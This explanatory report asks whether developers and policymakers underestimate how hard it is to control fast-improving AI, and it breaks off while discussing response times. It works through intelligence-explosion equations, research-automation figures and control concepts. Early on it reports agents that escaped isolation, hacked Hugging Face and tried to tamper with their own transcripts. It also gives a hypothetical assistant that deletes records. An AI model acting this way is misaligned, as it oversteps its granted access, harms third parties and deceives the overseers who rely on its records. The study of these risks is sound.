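# Do developers and policymakers underestimate how hard it is to control fast-improving AI?

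## Control, fast growth and what it means to underestimate the difficulty

Control of an AI system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop it. The means can be technical, such as software that monitors a model and cuts it off, or institutional, such as a law that lets a regulator block a release. Control has become a pressing subject because AI systems now do a large and growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, which could make their abilities grow much faster than they do today. Keeping control would then fall to frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the most capable level, and to the policymakers who oversee them. Whether they underestimate the difficulty is a question about both the technology and human judgment.

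### The basic terms

An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. If someone asks an AI assistant to tidy a database and it tries to delete the records that are awkward to sort, alignment has failed. People still have control if a permission setting blocks the deletion or an engineer notices and halts the assistant. The permission setting is a safeguard, which is a technical or institutional measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system.

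Alignment and control are related but different. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, while people might still control an unaligned one if their safety measures are sufficient. The paper adds in a footnote that whether measures are sufficient depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would be sufficient for highly capable systems. This matters because a safeguard that works on this year's model may fail on next year's, so people can lose control even with every safeguard still in place.

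In July 2026, a safeguard failed at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It was supposed to isolate roughly 1,200 agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) from one another while they worked on cybersecurity tests. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and attempted to tamper with their own transcripts.

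Writers use "control" loosely, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes work on loss of control for often leaving the word undefined. In engineering, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, control usually means regulating a running system to get a desired outcome, as a thermostat does. The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. A system that escaped its restrictions for an afternoon before engineers shut it down would not qualify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if the disruption is severe enough.

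Automation of AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing AI systems. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the same work would ordinarily take two to three days. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI carried out by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

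In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. A model would choose the experiments, write the training code, train and test the next model, and then give it the same job. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. People still chose most of the goals.

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Fully automating AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion, because progress could still slow down if each advance took sufficiently more work than the one before.

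### Wiener, Good and Collingridge

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a driver who sees a wall but hits it before the brakes can act. Wiener thought machines could put people in the driver's position just by being faster, without being any cleverer. People could still criticise what a machine did, but the criticism might have no effect "until long after it is relevant".

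In Wiener's analysis, correcting a machine depends on feedback, because a person needs to know when to act as well as have an action that works. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may have a working off switch and still go bankrupt by learning six months too late that production should have stopped. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they receive no signals about where their limbs are.

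Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance. He also concluded that where a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interrupt, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In present terms, the less control people have over a machine, the more depends on its alignment. His evidence was modest. He cited draughts programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who wrote them. His argument about time scales doesn't need stronger evidence, which is why it has aged well.

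Wiener was mainly concerned with how fast a machine acts. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good also considered how fast machines might improve. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity* (1993), Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

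The condition is close to circular, because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which they would already need to control well enough to trust its answer. Good did not dwell on this, and held that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that one would exist within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, which is a fair reason to be cautious about later forecasts of explosive growth, but it doesn't affect how hard the condition would be to meet.

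David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, examined how institutions control technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know what to change. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the motor car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once the harms were clear, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

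Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some ability to predict the harms, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thinks most technologies are somewhere between ignorance and knowledge gained too late, in a period when people can predict harms to some degree. This seems right, and speed matters most in that period. It lasted decades for the car, but a technology that changed as much in months would leave institutions very little time to learn and correct mistakes.

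### Three claims that people run together

Current arguments about fast growth and control usually contain three claims:

1. AI capabilities could grow very fast.
2. Control gets harder when they do.
3. The people in charge underestimate how much harder.

They need different kinds of evidence, and a good case for one of them can lend the others a plausibility they have not earned.

The claim about fast growth depends on measurements of how much AI research AI systems do and whether added research effort outpaces the rising difficulty of new advances. Chan and colleagues call the existing evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but see in it a coherent route to an intelligence explosion. Even conclusive evidence of fast growth would not settle whether AI can be controlled, because the development of safeguards might speed up too.

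Whether control gets harder depends on how quickly new dangers appear and how quickly working safeguards follow. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect the gap to widen. Society has less time to respond. As people drop out of the research, they lose chances to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system that helps to build its successor could corrupt it. But Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the gap might not widen. In largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI. AI systems might accelerate safety research. They might also surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so generally, which would leave more time to respond. The balance probably differs from one danger to the next. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while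 people have to make and administer every dose of vaccine. Some difficulties don't come from growth at all, as with Wiener's bottle factory, which got out of hand without improving.

The claim that developers and policymakers underestimate the difficulty compares how hard they expect control to be with how hard it turns out to be. It does not follow from the claims that growth will be fast and that control will be hard. A developer could expect both, be right about how hard control will be, and go ahead anyway. A developer could also misjudge the difficulty of controlling models that improve at today's pace.

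Public disputes divide roughly along these lines. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, which is largely about science and technology. They compared about 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments, one optimistic and one pessimistic, on whether AI threatens human existence, and looked for the root disagreements, the points where the two arguments diverged. Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40% of these disagreements, forecasts for 26%, current facts for 19% and values for 11%. Current facts had a larger share of the premises, at almost 39%.

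One of the pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They agree on the present state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. One of their central disagreements is about whether AI capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four of their other disagreements follow from this. LeCun expects countermeasures to emerge, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that after an existential failure there would be no chance to try again.

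The sample is podcast guests, and what they say in an interview may differ from what they believe. Still, the result makes it harder to show that developers or officials underestimate the problem. If experts disagree about forecasts and mechanisms, there is no agreed measure of the true difficulty to compare anyone's estimate with, so citing an expert who worries more than a given company does is not enough.

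### Underestimating in belief and underestimating in plans

People underestimate the difficulty of control when they expect it to be easier than it is. Whatever its leaders believe, an organisation can also underestimate the difficulty in its plans, when its budgets, staffing and schedules would be adequate only if control were easier. For example, a developer might expect a dangerous capability in 12 months and know that the safeguard for it will take 18 months to build. If the developer starts work on the safeguard today and keeps its release date, the safeguard will be six months late, even if both estimates are correct and everyone at the company knows them.

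An organisation's plans are weak evidence of what its leaders believe. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may choose differently because their objectives, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. They also warn against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", and note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. If an organisation's leaders hold an alarming belief but plan for a comfortable future, a survey of their opinions would not reveal the mistake.

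The distinction matters because many of those in charge have publicly said they are worried. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote a paper with Chan and colleagues that concludes, "Relative to the stakes, we are not sufficiently prepared." Anthropic has written that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them, and has stated the conditions under which it would expect to pause. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The published list of signatories does not include the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

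These statements show that the people in charge have noticed the problem, which refutes the crudest form of the third claim but not the rest of it. Nearly all of them say that growth *could* outpace control without saying by how much, so someone who expects control to become twice as hard and someone who expects it to become twenty times as hard could sign the same sentence. The governments' text also attributes the warning about pace to "leading scientists and executives", so it is poor evidence of what the signatories themselves expect. The paper by Chan and colleagues states that preparations are insufficient, which reads more like an admission that plans underestimate the difficulty than a defence against that charge.

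Anthropic's position is the most instructive because the company explains the gap between its beliefs and its conduct. It thinks that slowing development to gain time would probably be good if done effectively, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. If this explanation is accurate, the gap comes more from competition than from misjudgment. Better information about the risks would then do little to close it, though an agreement that bound competitors might. The explanation also suits a company that wants to continue development, so Anthropic's word alone cannot establish that competition is the real reason.

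The opposite error is to treat every warning as empty talk and every reassurance as ignorance, because then nothing could count against the claim that developers and policymakers underestimate the difficulty. A fair test of what they believe needs specific, dated predictions, such as how long a safeguard will hold or how many months a repair will take, and a record of what happened. The predictions would have to err mostly towards optimism to indicate underestimation, since errors in both directions would indicate only uncertainty. One failure, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, cannot establish that pattern.

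An outsider would test a developer's plans by comparing its capability forecasts with its timetable for safeguards, and checking whether the safeguards have enough money and staff for the faster forecasts or only for the slower ones. Internal records would help show whether managers misjudged a risk or knowingly accepted it. The claim that developers and policymakers underestimate the difficulty would be weaker if safeguards regularly worked before the capabilities they were meant for arrived, if predictions overestimated the difficulty about as often as they underestimated it, and if developers delayed releases whenever safety work fell behind.

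## How fast capabilities could grow

The gap between faster and slower forecasts of AI progress depends mostly on one feedback loop. AI systems do some of the research that improves AI systems, and the improved systems then do more of that research or do it better. This loop can speed up, hold a steady pace or slow down, depending on modest differences in two or three quantities that nobody has measured well.

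### The feedback loop

Better AI can come from hardware, such as faster chips, or from software, which includes algorithms, training data and code. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas a new chip design must wait years for manufacturing and construction. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, progress accelerates even though the stock of chips hardly changes.

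AI could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's day of work, because models produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours on one set of AI research tasks. That gives about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, while frontier developers employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also doesn't address whether 20 million researchers could all find useful work at the same time.

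In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined the simplest version of the loop, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the arithmetic. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

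Solomonoff's sum leaves out diminishing returns. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because people find the easy ideas first. Economists usually represent this with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Many recent takeoff models adapt the same equation to describe how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes to its own improvement.

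### The equation

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues write the growth of AI software as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The symbols mean the following:

- A is software quality. If this year's software needs a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
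- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to labour. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is E^λ / A^β. This rate rises with more labour and falls as ideas get harder to find.

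Full automation ties labour to software quality. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes k^λ · A^(λ−β). This rises as A rises only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is again 1.)

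Better software translates exactly into more researchers only when "better" means that it takes less computing power to run. If the software instead makes each AI system more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Ord points out that the equation describes a labour explosion, with ever more workers of the same ability. Ho and Whitfill (2025) write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. But one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not, so the equation could err in either direction.

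### A worked example

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. That makes r about 1.39. They set the first doubling of A at 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of improvement from software alone. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first four doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months.

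Taken literally, the equation then implies infinitely many further doublings in the next two months, so it must stop holding before they end. Chan and colleagues accept this, since computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1. The example is also too slow in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and doesn't allow for a sudden jump in the workforce on the day automation is complete.

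The published estimates of r have wide intervals, one of which extends down to about 0.73. If r is that low and β stays at 1.01, λ is also about 0.73, and each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last. The same nine doublings then take about eight years, and by the end software is improving at less than a fifth of today's pace.

Even a firm value of r would not determine the timing, because r is the ratio of λ and β and the timing depends on their difference. Ho and Whitfill consider estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, since values that high imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Halving both exponents in the example keeps r at 1.39 but lowers the difference to about 0.2. Progress still accelerates, but takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

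| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 121% | 98 months | 0.18 times |

These differences matter a good deal for control. Suppose a developer starts work on an 18-month safeguard on the day AI research is fully automated. With the top row's numbers, software doubles more than nine times before the safeguard is ready. With the bottom row's, it doubles about three times, which is still an eightfold improvement.

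### Diminishing returns

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

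Papers are a poor measure of effort. Counting only papers on language leaves out work that language models borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers), which came from computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Each year, its spending on compute (the computing power used for AI) grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, inputs and output grew at nearly the same rate, which puts r very close to 1. But this method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also learned from. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

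Chan and colleagues list further errors in the estimates. All the data come from years when the stock of chips was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have needed the extra chips. If so, the estimates are too high for a world in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. And economists have tested the underlying equation on economies that grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times. The case for r above 1 is respectable, but too uncertain to base a timeline on.

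### Compute and data

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows rapidly while the supply of chips stays fixed, most of them could end up waiting to run experiments. How much this slows progress depends on how well thought can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express as an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, better planning can make up for fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could also have set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

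Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used far more computing power per employee in response. With raw computing power as the measure, σ was 2.58, which suggests that substitution is easy. But the largest models also grew, so experiments at nearly full scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers achieve nothing without experiments.

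The second estimate rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. Still, other evidence suggests that scale matters. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that a larger workforce might get better at it.

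Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, in which labour can partly replace compute. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of research output, their estimates of r all fall to a third of their previous values, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6. In the worked example, each doubling would then take nearly 50% longer than the one before.

But a bottleneck that prevents an unlimited explosion can still allow a great deal of acceleration. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula with moderately strong bottlenecks, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30 times. Economists have used such formulas to argue that there will be no explosion, but at 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days. It would be little help to people trying to keep control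 of AI that progress eventually levels off.

Data could also limit progress. Chan and colleagues cite forecasts that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of its answers. This method suits AI research because an AI system can change code, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less because checking an answer may require a slow, expensive experiment. Data limits might therefore hold back acceleration in fields where answers are hard to verify, but not in AI research.

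### Tasks that resist automation

If AI systems did 90% of research work instantly and people took as long as ever over the other 10%, research would go only ten times as fast. The last tasks to be automated can therefore matter more than all the earlier ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect. In the model, each improvement in AI technology gets more research work out of the same chips and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Since research needs every kind of task, doing more of the automated ones adds little unless the human share keeps shrinking. The model leaves out limits on compute, so the only obstacle it covers is the work that still needs people.

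The same problem arises among the parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model training much more than others, so progress would come in spurts. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Once AI systems have made that gain, progress depends on the parts they improve less, and the acceleration may stop.

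Takeoff models have changed as researchers tried to account for such limits. Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy was an early formal model built around the growth of computing power. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth asked whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. A 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues models software, hardware and the economy together, with revenue from better AI paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues explain that its test for acceleration uses a table of how strongly each stock, such as algorithms or chips, speeds up the growth of every other stock. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a number calculated from all its entries, is above 1, so several feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Chan and colleagues cite the paper's finding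 that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could, in principle, overcome the drag from tasks that remain unautomated.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating research engineering, then all of AI research, and reaching superintelligence by 2027. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defending the argument on the newsletter site Interconnects, estimated that getting from automated engineering to fully automated research would take humans perhaps five years without AI help, and that AI engineers would shorten this. He called the scenario "quite aggressive, but plausible". The later AI Futures Model also allows for AI systems improving their research taste, or their judgment about which experiments are worth running.

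Research taste, which includes choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, is the part of AI research most likely to resist automation. Anthropic concedes that people are still better at this, but argues that most progress is incremental and needs little of it. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had made an unhelpful choice, and asked models for a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had gone wrong, and another Claude model judged the answers, these results don't show that the models have better judgment than researchers, and the rise over five months is more informative than either percentage.

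### Slow training runs and crowded research

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. Ord argues that such delays change the mathematics as well as the timetable. The equation treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately starts producing more gains. In reality, a developer has to finish one cycle before the next can benefit from it. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time.

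If cycles can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so software quality can't become infinite by that date, however large r is. For that to happen, the cycles would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total, as in Solomonoff's sum. Cycle lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

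Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the tools it uses, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the whole and would soon run out of gains. Ord finds it plausible that automation first shortens the cycles, which speeds up growth. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth continues at a fast but steady percentage rate until it approaches some ceiling.

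A minimum generation time limits how often new models appear, but each model can still be much better than the last. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. Twelve modest improvements a year might be easier to control than three enormous ones, even if the total improvement were the same.

Adding more AI researchers may also speed up progress only to a point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard models let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. AI research also has steps that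 must happen in order. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which is harder for copies of one model because they tend to share the same biases. Trammell thinks that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

Better coordination tools may raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If that number rises as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises too slowly, automation raises the growth rate once, with no further acceleration. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies. A frontier developer could now run an experiment that Trammell suggests, giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents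 stop helping.

### The measured pace

The best-known measure of recent progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it mostly on software tasks. In March 2024 the best Claude model had a time horizon of about four minutes. A year later the figure was about an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. Time horizons once doubled about every seven months, but METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours.

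At the beginning of 2026, a commentary titled *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold per year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). By November it had not slowed. If the rate holds until mid-2028, the time horizon will pass 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, which agrees with a similar extrapolation by Chan and colleagues.

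A model can have a long time horizon without being good at research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. By January 2026 the newest models were failing few of the available tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so the measure was nearing the limit of what it could measure. Ord adds that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, not that it had unlimited intelligence.

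Developers' internal figures give more direct evidence about the feedback loop. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. Some of the code also goes into tools and fixes that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make, and people may not be able to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

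In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. Caution about such estimates is sensible because Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. By August, Anthropic's measure of autonomous work had reached 26%. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by only about a third. The actual gain is probably larger because AI assists with much of the remaining work.

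The gains are far bigger when someone else sets the goal and the scoring. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expected AI to improve across many tasks without becoming superhuman in narrow ones. These results count against that expectation. He also expected AI to keep working under largely the same constraints as people, and the evidence on compute and training time is more favourable to the sceptics on that point.

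### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out from such figures whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling one goes with doubling the other. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each 4.5-point gain would therefore have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

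Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%, assuming Anthropic's fourfold gain is accurate and spreading it over the 16 points that Claude models gained after February 2025. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the feedback loop slows unless people keep adding chips and staff. They stress that 9% is an average over a period when the effect was growing, so it could pass 15% soon. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence the same way.

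However, this conclusion is fragile because the threshold depends on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates of that differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain per year, but they also cite a tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Other corrections point the opposite way. Staff probably overstate their own gains, and research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. The steady doubling time in METR's results through 2026 is also mild evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun.

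More modelling is unlikely to settle how fast capabilities could grow while the inputs are this poor. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets developers spend on running AI systems as researchers, and almost no direct evidence of how much a given gain in capability adds to research effort. Developers could measure both, but until they publish the results, outsiders have to plan for a range that includes a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half and a slowdown lasting most of a decade.

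## How long it takes people and institutions to respond

If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, a safety review that takes three months today will still take three months unless someone finds a way to shorten it, and far more will change during the review. Response time is the time from when a new capability or problem appears to when a working safeguard is in place. Improvements in AI shorten some parts of it but hardly affect others, which is the main reason to expect fast progress to make control harder.

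### What a fixed delay costs

If software quality doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) during a response that takes t months. Chan and colleagues estimate that it currently doubles every 4.5 months, which means it grows about 1.6-fold during a three-month review. At ten times that pace, it would double roughly every two weeks. The same review would then span 6.7 doublings, or about 100-fold growth.

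The change during the review increases so steeply because progress compounds. Making progress ten times as fast raises the 1.6 to the tenth power, rather than multiplying it by ten. At that pace, the reviewers would have to finish in about nine days to hold the change to 1.6-fold.

| Response time | Growth in software quality at today's pace | Growth at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1.05-fold | 1.6-fold |
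| 15 days | 1.08-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |
| 1 year | 6.3-fold | 100 million-fold |

Growth would almost certainly hit some limit before reaching the last figure, but at that pace, an institution that needs a year to respond would act too late to matter.

These numbers measure change but not danger, since a hundredfold gain in efficiency might add no dangerous ability, while one small gain might add a very dangerous one. The delay also does little harm unless the developer keeps training and using new models while waiting for the review.

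Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the comparison between capability and control as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Sienicki and Sienicki compare the consequential things AI systems can do with the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. If AI capabilities grow faster than that capacity, the gap widens. They also describe a lag, which occurs when important changes to a system come faster than people can assess and respond to them. If a developer makes one such change every three months, a three-month review can just keep up. If it makes one every nine days, it will have made about ten more by the time the first review ends.

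Sienicki and Sienicki call such results "mathematical consequences of the representation, not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control". Capability and control have no common scale, so nobody can calculate the gap between them. That gap may also leave a safe margin while it widens, or already be unsafe while it stays the same. A single score for control could hide a fatal weakness, because excellent monitoring does not make up for a permission that nobody should have granted. The hundredfold figure measures only one kind of AI progress, not control. Assessing control requires looking at how long real responses take.

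### From detection to deployment

To respond to a problem, people have to detect it, understand it, decide what to do, build a safeguard and deploy it. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 provide dates for several of these steps.

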